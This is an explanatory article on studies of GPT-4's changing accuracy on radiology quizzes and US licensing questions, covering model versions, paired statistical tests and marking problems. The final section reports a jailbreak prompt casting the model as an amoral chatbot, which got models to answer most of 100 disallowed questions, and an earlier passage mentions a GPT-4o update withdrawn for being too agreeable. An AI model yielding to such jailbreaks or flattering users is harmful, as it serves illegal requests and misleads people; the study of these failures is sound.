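# Did GPT-4 get worse at medical tasks? Studies of performance drift, their measurement problems and the proposed causes

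## GPT-4's versions and what drift means

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and medical researchers soon began testing it on licensing questions, radiology quiz cases and published case reports. OpenAI kept changing the model during this testing. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups gave successive versions the same medical tasks, or repeated a test weeks or months later, and compared the scores. Some found that accuracy had fallen, while others found that it had risen or hardly changed. Drift is the usual word for a change over time, for better or worse, in how a model service answers the same inputs.

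A lower score on a second test is, by itself, weak evidence that the model got worse. The researcher may have tested a different version than intended, the same version may have produced different answers by chance, or a different grader may have marked more strictly. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which versions existed at the time, how people accessed them, and how to compare two sets of answers to the same questions.

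### Versions and retirements

People can use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT, the company's website and app, or through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send questions and receive answers. GPT-4 became available to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Many developers were on a waiting list for the API until July, when OpenAI opened the model to all paying customers, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*.

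Each version of GPT-4 in the API has a dated name. The March 2023 version is gpt-4-0314, and its successor, released on 13 June 2023, is gpt-4-0613. These dated, nominally fixed versions are called snapshots. The undated name "gpt-4" is an alias that OpenAI can point at a new snapshot. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gave developers two weeks' notice that the alias would move from the March snapshot to the June one on 27 June. On that schedule, a researcher who called "gpt-4" on 20 June was still testing the March model, even though the June model was already out.

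OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo as a preview on 6 November 2023. It presented the model as the next generation of GPT-4, with knowledge of events up to April 2023, room for more than 300 pages of text in one request, and input at a third of the old price. A second preview came in January 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4 model for ChatGPT and via API* (2024) reported the general release on 9 April. OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that it described as having GPT-4-level intelligence, on 13 May 2024, and the model had three dated snapshots that year.

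| Version | Name in the API | Released | API shutdown date set by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March) | gpt-4-0314 | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 (June) | gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, first preview | gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, second preview | gpt-4-0125-preview | January 2024 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 April 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
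| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI removed these models from ChatGPT before it removed them from the API. It replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o on 30 April 2025, then announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are customised chatbots, until 3 April.

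The API dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which listed the first Turbo preview under both the March and the October 2026 shutdowns. A developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* reported that it had already been removed in March. By November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo among its upcoming shutdowns, which fits the October date. Of the models in the table, only the two later GPT-4o snapshots are still available through OpenAI's standard API in early December 2026, and they are due to shut down in about six weeks. OpenAI mentions that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so some private copies may still run. Researchers can no longer test the March and June 2023 snapshots through the standard API, so arguments about them have to rely on answers saved at the time.

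### Snapshot, alias or website

How much anyone can know about the GPT-4 version behind a score depends on how the researcher accessed the model. Researchers can be most certain of the version when they call a dated snapshot. In July 2023 OpenAI promised of these snapshots that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Outsiders cannot inspect the model to check this, but the promise is explicit and covers a named version.

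A study that called the alias can still be traced to a model version if it gives the dates of its queries. In 2026 "gpt-4" still pointed to gpt-4-0613, so API calls to "gpt-4" in 2024 or 2025 most likely reached that June 2023 model, long after OpenAI had released newer ones. OpenAI still moves aliases to new snapshots. Its *Changelog* for 13 January 2026 lists several audio and video aliases switching to December 2025 snapshots, along with the dated names for anyone who wants the older versions.

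The website gives the least control over which model is tested. Until April 2025 its menu offered "GPT-4" with no date attached. The release notes don't record a change of model behind that menu item, but other accounts suggest there was one. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, wrote of "ChatGPT with GPT4 Turbo" on the day of the November 2023 launch, and the newsletter article *Generative AI as Development Platform* described Turbo as the model that now underpinned ChatGPT. The following April, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI rolls out upgraded GPT-4 Turbo model to ChatGPT's premium tiers* (2024) quoted OpenAI's post that the new Turbo had reached paying users. In a forum thread, *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, one user claimed without a source that the real GPT-4 had gone in November 2023. A paper that used the website in early 2024 and names its model as "GPT-4" probably tested some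 form of GPT-4 Turbo, but the available evidence can't confirm this.

The website's features also changed. Web browsing entered beta on 12 May 2023, was removed on 3 July, returned on 27 September and left beta on 17 October, after which subscribers no longer had to switch on the beta setting. This is a serious difference between test dates for a medical quiz with published answers, because a model that can search the web may find them. Personal instructions and, from 2024, a memory of earlier chats could also affect the replies. Until August 2023, each new chat opened with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 unless the subscriber selected GPT-4, so a tester who forgot to do so would have recorded a GPT-3.5 answer as GPT-4's.

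### Training, capability and behaviour

Developers build a model like GPT-4 in stages. In pre-training, a very large network of numerical parameters learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, which takes months and a great deal of money. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not yet hold a conversation. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller body of material, such as people's feedback on its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat regularly. Between rounds, the model stays the same unless people change it, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains.

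Fine-tuning has side effects that are hard to predict. In the same article, Stanford data scientist James Zou compared it to gene editing, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere in the organism. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that although its new versions had improved on most measures, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour, a distinction needed to interpret the medical studies. Capability is what the model can do under some prompt (the text a user sends), while behaviour is what it does under the prompt actually used. On the essay's account, pre-training supplies most of the capability, and fine-tuning can bring a capability out or suppress it. If so, we should expect capability to stay much the same from one fine-tuned version to the next and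 behaviour to change a good deal.

A model's behaviour can change without its ability getting worse, as an experiment with computer code shows. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 snapshots on 50 programming problems, with an instruction to return only code. Unedited, 52% of the March outputs ran and passed the tests, compared with 10% of the June outputs. But the June snapshot often wrapped its code in formatting marks, which a computer cannot run. When everything except the code was removed, the March figure stayed at 52% and the June figure rose to 70%. The June snapshot was, if anything, better at writing correct programs, but much worse at following the instruction to return only code.

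A medical test score measures a model's behaviour. A lower score is not enough to show that the model has lost a capability, because a different wording of the question might still produce the right answer, though that doesn't help a doctor who words the question in the ordinary way. The argument that capability stayed the same is most plausible for the March and June 2023 snapshots, which were only three months apart. GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge extended to later events than GPT-4's, so OpenAI must have trained it on newer text, and a comparison of GPT-4 with Turbo or GPT-4o may well reflect a real difference in the models' knowledge.

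### Four things that get called drift

Writers use "drift" to describe the replacement of one version with another, an unannounced change under the same name, random variation between runs, or a change in the questions or grading. Only the first two change the service itself, but the other two can change a score just as much.

Replacement is the easiest to study if the researcher names both snapshots, because the results then apply to two known models.

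Changes are harder to identify when a model keeps the same name. GPT-4o is the best-documented case in the family. OpenAI updated it in ChatGPT on 27 March 2025 and again on 25 April, then withdrew the second update on 29 April because the answers had become too agreeable. The company announced these changes, but the name in the menu stayed the same, so a paper that says only "GPT-4o, April 2025" leaves it unclear which version was tested. Faults in the surrounding software can have a similar effect. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier. Anyone who tested them on X-rays before the fix and again a week later might have seen an improvement under the same names. These cases don't establish that GPT-4 changed in this way in 2023, but they show that an unchanged name is poor evidence of an unchanged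 service. A change in speed doesn't show that the model has changed either, since OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without altering its parameters.

Random variation can change a model's answers even when the model itself stays the same. A model such as GPT-4 picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how large a part chance plays. Even at low temperatures, the same version can answer the same question differently, a property known as nondeterminism. OpenAI added a "seed" setting in November 2023 to make outputs repeatable, but promised consistency only "most of the time". Chen and colleagues measured this variation on an opinion survey of 1,506 questions, with the temperature at 0.1. Running the March version of GPT-3.5 twice changed 2.8% of its answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%. Between the March and June versions,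 27% changed. The repeated runs show how much change to expect from chance, and the much larger difference between versions is good evidence that something else had altered GPT-3.5.

The choice of test questions can exaggerate or conceal a decline. Chen and colleagues first asked the two GPT-4 snapshots whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers with no small factors and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", so both were about equally useless at the task. Chen and colleagues later added 500 randomly drawn composites, many of them easy to spot as multiples of 2 or 5, and accuracy was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The snapshots were the same each time,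 so the size of the fall depended on the numbers chosen. Medical tests run the same risk when the second round uses different cases or a different grader decides which diagnoses are correct.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The best way to compare two versions is to give both the same questions and to look at each question in turn, a paired comparison. Suppose 200 questions and these invented results:

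| | Later version right | Later version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version right** | 150 | 20 |
| **Earlier version wrong** | 8 | 22 |

The earlier version scores 170 out of 200, or 85%, and the later one 158, or 79%. Only the 28 discordant pairs, the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, are evidence of which version is better. Both versions got right or both got wrong the other 172 questions, which are in the top-left and bottom-right cells.

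McNemar's test asks whether those pairs lean in one direction more than chance would produce. Let *b* be the number of questions that went from wrong to right, here 8, and *c* the number that went from right to wrong, here 20. If nothing has changed but luck, each discordant pair is as likely to fall one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. Among *b* + *c* tosses one expects half to land in *b*, with a standard deviation of half the square root of *b* + *c*. Measuring the distance from that expectation in standard deviations gives

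z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

which here is −12 divided by 5.29, or −2.27. Chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about 2% of the time, and researchers conventionally take anything under 5% as significant. (With only a handful of discordant pairs it is better to work out the coin-toss probabilities exactly.) A significant result means that the changes lean one way. Whether the model, the prompt or the marker was responsible is a separate matter.

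The same six-point fall can be much weaker evidence of a real change. If 20 questions had gone from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong, the scores would still be 85% and 79%, but z would be −1.66, and a difference at least that large occurs by chance about one time in ten. A paired test can also detect a change that an unpaired test misses. Anyone who treated the two scores in the table as coming from separate sets of 200 questions would get a z of about −1.56 and conclude that little had changed.

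Two versions can get the same score while differing on many questions. With 20 questions going each way, both versions would score 85% and z would be zero, yet 40 of the 200 questions would have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The mismatch rate captures these changes. It is the share of questions on which two runs or two versions give different final answers, right or wrong. It is at least as large as the share of discordant pairs, because it also counts questions where both versions gave different wrong answers. If 6 of the 22 questions that both versions got wrong (the bottom-right cell) had drawn two different wrong answers, the mismatch rate in the example would be 34 out of 200, or 17%. Some studies instead report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than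 chance.

A paper that reports only two total scores gives readers *b* − *c* but not *b* + *c*. They can see how far the score moved, but they cannot run McNemar's test or tell how many answers changed.

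## Radiology quiz cases: March 2023, June 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo

The journal *Radiology* publishes a monthly quiz for specialists called "Diagnosis Please". Each case presents a real patient's history and images, and readers choose a diagnosis before checking the published answer. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Accuracy and Drift*, gave 287 of these cases to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's June snapshot did worse than its March snapshot, a result the researchers called "unexpected".

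The cases dated from 1998 to 2023. Li's group gave the models radiologists' existing written descriptions of the scans, known as findings, instead of the images. Each model received every case in three forms: the history alone, the findings alone, and both together. For each form, it listed five possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), and the group counted the answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the five.

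AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 shows improvement over GPT-3.5 in text-based imaging cases*, a news report on the study, says that GPT-4's accuracy fell by 5.92 percentage points from March to June, while GPT-3.5's rose by 2.79. GPT-4 still led GPT-3.5 by 11 points in June, down from 19.8 in March.

Li's group also compared accuracy across ten subspecialties, using breast imaging as the reference, and found significantly higher accuracy only in head and neck cases. They put GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 at 17.3% across all subspecialties and both snapshots. The simple average of GPT-4's leads in the two snapshots is about 15.4 points, so the 17.3% presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors. None of these comparisons tests whether GPT-4's fall from March to June was more than chance.

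### Is a fall of 17 cases more than chance?

Of the 287 cases, GPT-4 got a net 17 fewer right in June (5.92%), and GPT-3.5 got a net 8 more right (2.79%). AuntMinnie calls these percentages overall accuracy without saying which of the three inputs they describe. Both correspond to whole numbers of cases, which suggests that they describe a single input, most likely the history and findings together.

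McNemar's test uses the number of cases that changed between right and wrong, but AuntMinnie reports only the net change. By the formula for z, a net fall of 17 cases is significant at the usual 5% level only if 75 or fewer cases changed, about a quarter of the set. AuntMinnie also reports no absolute scores, confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true change) or repeated runs of the same snapshot.

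| Cases that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | z | Probability of a change this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 4 | −3.40 | 0.07% |
| 51 | 34 | 17 | −2.38 | 1.7% |
| 75 | 46 | 29 | −1.96 | 5.0% |
| 101 | 59 | 42 | −1.69 | 9.1% |

(A more cautious version of the test, with what statisticians call a continuity correction, lowers the limit to about 66.)

A small experiment gives some idea of how often answers to these cases change by chance. In late 2023, Zhu, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Step into the era of large multimodal models*, tested GPT-4V, the form of GPT-4 that accepts images, three times on each of 16 quiz cases. Two of the cases clearly changed between right and wrong. In one, the model twice gave the wrong diagnosis of mucopolysaccharidosis, a metabolic disease, then correctly named a rare joint disorder. In the other, it gave the right brain disease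 first and then two different wrong ones. Any two of the three tries therefore differ in correctness on one or two of the 16 cases, which would scale up to about 18 to 36 out of 287.

Sixteen cases are very few, and Zhu's group recorded one diagnosis from the images, while Li's group accepted any of five from text. A new snapshot would also change some answers, in addition to those that change by chance. Even so, 36 is well below 75. GPT-4's answers to these cases more likely than not got worse between March and June, but the published differences don't establish it.

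GPT-3.5's gain of 8 cases is much weaker evidence of a real change. By the same formula, it would be significant only if 16 or fewer cases had changed. An exact coin-toss calculation, which is better for such small numbers, lowers the limit to 12. So few changes among 287 cases would be surprising. Still, the gain is some evidence that stricter marking didn't cause GPT-4's fall, because a marker who had become stricter between the two sets of answers should have lowered GPT-3.5's score too.

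A real change in the answers could still be a change in behaviour with no loss of medical knowledge, since the wording of the instructions alone can move a score by this much. Cesur and Güneş (2024), in *Optimizing Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT*, tried several prompts on 124 chest cases. GPT-4 got 53.2% right when it received the questions with no added instructions. With a detailed prompt that gave it the role of an experienced professor of radiology, it reached 59.7%, according to Nguyen, Bronson and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy*. That gain of 6.5 points is slightly larger than the fall Li's group found. GPT-3.5 went from 25% to 56.5%, partly because it had given no answer to a third of the cases when it had no instructions. The June snapshot of GPT-4 may have known as much radiology as the March one and made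 less of the prompt that Li's group happened to use. (The group's own suggestion was that OpenAI had been optimising for competing metrics such as safety or speed, which a comparison of scores can't test.)

### The GPT-4 Turbo follow-up

The same six researchers then tested the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo on 287 "Diagnosis Please" cases, expecting it to beat its predecessors. *Regression in GPT-4 Turbo’s Diagnostic Accuracy for Generating Radiology Differential Diagnoses* (Li, Gupta and colleagues) reports that the model listed the correct diagnosis in 43 cases (15%) from the history alone, 119 (41%) from the findings alone and 132 (46%) from both together. The researchers concluded that its accuracy had regressed from the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

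Three radiologists with an average of 13 years' experience assessed the lists blind and settled disagreements by discussion. But Li and colleagues compared the results with scores from the earlier work, and they mention no new run of the older snapshots. They also don't state the prompt or the settings, so readers can't check that these matched the ones from 2023. If the panel saw only GPT-4 Turbo's answers, blinding could not stop it from marking more strictly than whoever marked the answers a year earlier.

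The researchers could have removed most of this doubt. Both 2023 snapshots were still available through the API in the spring of 2024, so the researchers could have sent all three versions the same prompt, mixed the answers together and had one panel grade them. Regrading the saved 2023 answers alongside the new ones would have been less work and nearly as good.

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy ranged from 4 out of 6 in obstetric cases to 0 out of 26 in genitourinary cases, which involve the kidneys, bladder and reproductive organs. If that range refers to the combined input, and the model had a 46% chance of getting each case right, it would miss all 26 by chance about once in nine million attempts. GPT-4 Turbo may have been unusually bad at these cases, but a fault in preparing or marking one batch would produce the same result. Without those 26 cases, the overall score would be 51%.

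Li and colleagues compared some of the new answers with those of the March 2023 snapshot and noticed that GPT-4 Turbo ranked correct diagnoses lower, dropped some that GPT-4 had listed, and left out eponyms (diseases named after people). These observations are better evidence than the difference in total scores, because they compare two versions on the same case. They are only examples, though, and the group doesn't report how many cases GPT-4 Turbo answered better.

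The three observations also affect the score differently. A correct diagnosis that slips from first place to fourth still counts under top-five scoring, so the 46% can't reflect that kind of decline, although a doctor reading the list would notice it. A correct diagnosis that disappears from the list loses a point. Whether a missing eponym loses a point depends on the marker. A model that describes a disease accurately without using the name in the answer key may still have recognised it.

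### Marking a list of diagnoses

A multiple-choice exam has one correct letter for each question, but a free-text diagnosis can be partly right, too general, or right under another name. The 16 cases that Zhu and colleagues published with the model's answers show how much this matters. On a strict reading, two of the 16 first answers match the reference diagnosis. A lenient marker could accept four more:

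| Reference diagnosis | GPT-4V's first answer |
|---|---|
| Delayed posthypoxic leukoencephalopathy | Hypoxic ischaemic encephalopathy or anoxic brain injury |
| Loeffler endocarditis | Löffler endocarditis or eosinophilic myocarditis |
| Ectopic thyroid goitre in the porta hepatis | Ectopic thyroid tissue in the porta hepatis |
| Cerebral venous infarct from a clot in the internal cerebral vein, with COVID-19 | Cerebral venous thrombosis secondary to a lung condition, possibly an infection |

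The same answers would score 12.5% or 37.5%, depending on the marker. A sample of sixteen cases will exaggerate the effect, but Li's group found a difference of only six points between March and June, which a much smaller shift in marking strictness could produce.

Another study, *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* (Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2024), tested the three models on 324 "Diagnosis Please" cases and counted any ambiguous or incomplete answer as wrong. In the clot case, GPT-4o identified the clot in the brain but didn't explicitly mention COVID-19 as a possible cause, so it got no credit. The journal doesn't publish its marking criteria, so each research group has to invent its own and the researchers couldn't check whether the quiz would have accepted GPT-4o's answer.

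### Ueda's 54% and the newer models

Daiju Ueda and colleagues in Osaka tested GPT-4 on 313 of these cases through the ChatGPT website, starting soon after the model became available there. They published in July 2023, before Li's group had published anything on the cases. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Challenging Radiology Diagnostic Quizzes vs ChatGPT* (2023) gives the main result as 54%, which looks like a natural baseline for GPT-4 Turbo's 46%.

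The 54% and 46% scores measure different things. Ueda's group asked ChatGPT for a differential diagnosis and then for one final answer, and 54% of the final answers were correct (170 of 313, according to Morton's *ChatGPT tested on case-based imaging quizzes*). GPT-4 Turbo was scored more leniently, because a case counted as correct if any of its five suggestions was right. The closest comparison to its 46% is the 61% of cases in which GPT-4's list included the correct diagnosis, so the real gap is larger than the 54% and 46% scores suggest.

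| | GPT-4 in ChatGPT, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 release | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 313 | 287 | 324 |
| Correct diagnosis listed, from history | 22% | 15% | not tested |
| Correct diagnosis listed, from findings | 57% | 41% | not tested |
| Correct diagnosis listed, from both | 61% | 46% | 49% |
| First or final diagnosis correct, from both | 54% | not reported | 41% |
| Length of list | undefined | five | three |
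| Markers | two radiologists | three radiologists | three radiologists |

A gap of 15 points on about 300 cases is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from the choice of cases, because Li and colleagues excluded any with "information leaks", where the text reveals the answer. Their set is 26 cases smaller than Ueda's. If Ueda's set contained 26 such cases and GPT-4 got every one right, removing them would leave 165 correct answers out of 287, or 57%. So leaks could explain about four points of the gap, and the other eleven must come from the model, the prompt or the marking.

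The mix of diseases probably differed too. In the Osaka study, GPT-4 did best on cardiovascular radiology, with 23 correct final diagnoses out of 29, and worst on musculoskeletal radiology, with 28 out of 66. *Empowering Radiologists with ChatGPT-4o* (Cesur, Gunes and colleagues, 2024) reports that Li's first study had only 17 cardiovascular cases. Either the exclusions removed many cardiovascular cases or the two groups classified the cases differently. A difference of a dozen cases can't change the overall score by much, but the two studies clearly didn't use the same test.

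GPT-4 Turbo scored between a quarter and a third lower than GPT-4 on each of the three inputs. GPT-4 Turbo could be the weaker model, or the panel could have marked its answers more strictly, which would lower its scores whatever information it was given.

GPT-4o also scored well below Ueda's GPT-4, but this may not reflect a real decline. Sonoda and colleagues, who tested the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 with the temperature at zero, suggested that their strict marking might be the reason. The same panel gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 62% when counting all three of its suggestions, so strict marking didn't rule out a high score. But nobody knows what the panel would have given GPT-4. Their study is good evidence that Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4o, because the researchers tested both models on the same cases with the same prompt and markers.

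Comparing scores across studies can also suggest that GPT-4 Turbo was an improvement. Nguyen and colleagues combined 28 radiology studies and found that the correct diagnosis was on GPT-4 Turbo's list in 72% of cases and on GPT-4's in 56%. Their GPT-4 Turbo figure comes from 801 cases, none of them from "Diagnosis Please". The studies also used at least ten prompt styles, and of those with a known list length, most asked for three diagnoses and a few asked for five. The review doesn't refute the regression that Li and colleagues reported, but it shows that the direction of the difference can depend on which studies one compares.

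### Written findings, leaks and published answers

Most of the information in these tests comes from the radiologists' text. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT’s diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information*, compared GPT-4 working from written findings with GPT-4V working from images on the same 106 musculoskeletal cases. GPT-4 got the final diagnosis right in 43% of cases, GPT-4V in 8%, and a radiologist in training in 41%. On 140 neuroradiology cases, Suthar and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Radiology*, found that GPT-4 got 4% right from the history alone and 58% once it had all the written findings.

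Recognizing that a lesion is worth describing and describing it in the right terms is already much of a radiologist's work. The people who wrote up the quiz cases also knew the diagnosis, and may have stressed the features that point to it. Ueda's group acknowledged that such descriptions may have raised GPT-4's score. This matters less for drift, because two versions that receive the same text get the same help. But if the lower June score means GPT-4 got worse, it got worse at naming a disease from an expert's description. Li's study provides no evidence about how well it read scans.

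Leaked answers similarly raise every score and hide some of the difference between versions, because almost any version will get a case right when the text contains the answer. Li and colleagues dropped such cases entirely, while Sonoda and colleagues deleted only the sentences that contained answers. Leaks are common enough to matter. Cesur and colleagues had to discard 7 of 91 cases from a similar heart-imaging quiz because the text already contained the answer.

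Contamination is harder to remove, since the journal's answers are available online and may have been in the training data. Ueda's group found no significant difference in accuracy between cases from before and after GPT-4's training cutoff in September 2021. This is at best weak evidence against contamination, because the quiz is monthly and only about 20 of the 313 cases can have appeared after the cutoff. A comparison with so few cases could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points.

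The scores from the history alone are a rough second check for memorisation, since a model that had memorised a case might recognise it from the patient's history. Given only the history, GPT-4 named the correct disease in 22% of cases and GPT-4 Turbo in 15%, and in some of those a good doctor could have done the same. Recognising the history therefore can't explain most of the correct answers, although the wording of the findings might trigger recall when the history doesn't.

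Contamination can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo scored lower than GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo's training text ran later than that of the 2023 snapshots, so it was more likely to include the newest published answers, and contamination should have helped it more.

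## US medical licensing questions in the Stanford and Berkeley comparison

The results of the radiology studies depended heavily on who marked the answers, but a computer program can mark a multiple-choice exam. Chen and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on 340 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors in the US have to pass. The March snapshot answered 86.6% correctly and the June snapshot 82.4%, which the researchers called a slight decrease.

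The first draft of the study, from July 2023, covered four tasks, none of them medical. A revision dated 1 August included the licensing questions, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024, as Gary Price (2024) noted on infoDOCKET.

The researchers sent the same questions to named snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through the API. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation and kept the default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can place before a user's message. In the medical prompt, they told the model that it was an expert in medical exams and asked it to think step by step, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. They also told it to write "The answer is (X)", where X was the chosen letter. Software could then extract the letter and compare it with the answer key.

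This design is much better than that of the GPT-4 Turbo follow-up in radiology, which compared new answers with scores from earlier work. The researchers also reported the mismatch rate, which Li's radiology group left out. The rate was based only on the extracted letters, so two replies with the same letter but different reasoning counted as a match.

### The medical scores

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
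|---|---|---|
| Correct, March snapshot | 86.6% | 54.3% |
| Correct, June snapshot | 82.1% or 82.4% | 54.7% |
| Answers that changed | 12.2% | 27.9% |
| Average reply, March snapshot | 58.5 characters | 94.2 characters |
| Average reply, June snapshot | 57.7 characters | 349.2 characters |

The published numbers differ slightly between the text and the charts. GPT-4's June score is 82.4% in the text and 82.1% in the charts, a drop of either 4.2 or 4.5 points. GPT-3.5's score fell by 0.8 points according to the text but rose by 0.4 points according to the charts.

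The percentages don't all fit 340 questions either, since no whole number of correct answers out of 340 rounds to 86.6%. The March scores and the mismatch rates of both models fit 337 questions, while the June scores fit 340. The March answers to three questions are probably missing from the data. If so, GPT-4's answers changed on 41 of the 337 questions and GPT-3.5's changed on 94.

GPT-3.5 changed its answers to more than a quarter of the questions, but its score stayed almost the same. Chen and colleagues noted that the June versions corrected earlier errors and made new ones. GPT-4 changed far fewer answers, but more of its changes were for the worse than for the better.

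### Why 266 questions are enough

The mismatch rate is an upper limit on the share of discordant pairs, so we can run McNemar's test without seeing the individual answers. In a test of *n* questions, the net fall is 0.042*n* and at most 0.122*n* questions changed between right and wrong. Leaving out the minus sign, the test gives

z = 0.042*n* / √(0.122*n*) = 0.120 √*n*

or more, if fewer questions changed. This reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, at 266 questions. With 340 questions z is at least 2.22, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 3% of the time. Someone who had only the two total scores, and treated them as coming from separate sets of questions, would have put the probability at about 13% and concluded very little.

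Nondeterminism doesn't undermine this result. Running an unchanged model twice would change some answers, but about as many would improve as get worse. Nondeterminism does make the 12.2% harder to interpret. The paper doesn't report a second run of either GPT-4 snapshot on the medical questions, so nobody can say how many of the 41 changes would have happened with an unchanged model.

The fall is barely statistically significant, though, and its true size could plausibly be anything from half a percentage point to eight points. If three March answers are missing, the net fall on the shared questions was between 12 and 16 correct answers, and a net fall of 12 among about 40 changed answers would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The study also made sixteen comparisons (eight tasks and two models), so roughly one could be expected to reach the 5% level by chance.

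However, these calculations assume that almost every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. GPT-4 got at least 31 questions wrong both times, and it probably switched from one wrong letter to another on a few of them. Each such switch means one fewer discordant pair (a question answered correctly only once), which makes the same net fall more statistically significant. On balance, the June snapshot's lower score was probably not due to chance, and the evidence for that is stronger here than in the radiology study.

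### Answers a program can't read

Any statistical significance applies to the answers as the program marked them. If a reply named the right option but left out the expected phrase, the program may have counted it as wrong. A net fall of 14 with 42 discordant pairs means that 28 questions went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. If two of those 28 June replies were correct but unreadable to the program, the result would no longer be significant. If the researchers left unreadable replies out of the mismatch rate but marked them wrong when calculating accuracy, 12.2% isn't an upper limit.

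Two of the study's other tasks show how large this kind of evaluation artefact can be. In the programming test, removing the formatting marks around the code turned GPT-4's apparent collapse into a gain. GPT-3.5's score fell from 22% in March to 2% in June with the marks included, but rose from 46% to 48% without them.

The same problem produced an apparent improvement in GPT-4's score, from 1.2% to 37.8%, on a test of 7,405 questions that each required several facts. The researchers used LangChain, a common software framework, to let the models look things up in Wikipedia. In Chen and colleagues' example, the question was whether two politicians were Democrats or Republicans. The March snapshot correctly answered that both were Democrats, but not in the format LangChain required, so the software returned an error message instead.

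The researchers released their prompts and the responses from both snapshots, so anyone can still count the June medical replies that lack a readable answer letter, even though OpenAI has since shut the snapshots down.

### Following instructions and refusing to answer

Chen and colleagues suspected that many of their results arose because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. To test this, they wrote instructions that didn't belong to any particular task, such as to give an answer in a set form, stop apologising, or format a text in a certain way. GPT-4's compliance with the answer-extraction instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June snapshot kept using capital letters.

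That number is alarming for such a trivial fault because a strict program treats a wrong capital as a complete failure, while a person reading the same reply would hardly notice. But the June snapshot also made obvious mistakes. When asked to capitalise every letter of a sentence and add a comma to each word, it put a comma after each letter. It followed the two instructions about as well as the March snapshot when they were given separately, but its accuracy fell by a further 9.2% when they were combined.

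It is unclear whether this lowered GPT-4's score on the medical questions. The average reply was almost the same length in both snapshots, which suggests that most replies had the same format. But a dozen oddly formatted replies out of 340 would barely change that average, and if they were marked wrong, they would account for nearly all of the fall in the score.

Refusals could lower a medical score in the same way, because a model that declines to answer gets no mark. GPT-4 did become more reluctant in this period. The researchers wrote 100 questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, such as how to make money by breaking the law, and labelled the replies by hand:

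| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered them inside a "jailbreak" prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, and this one told the model to play an amoral chatbot. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. The June snapshot also apologised and declined without the paragraph of explanation that the March snapshot had given. Its replies to the plain questions averaged 141 characters, down from 652.

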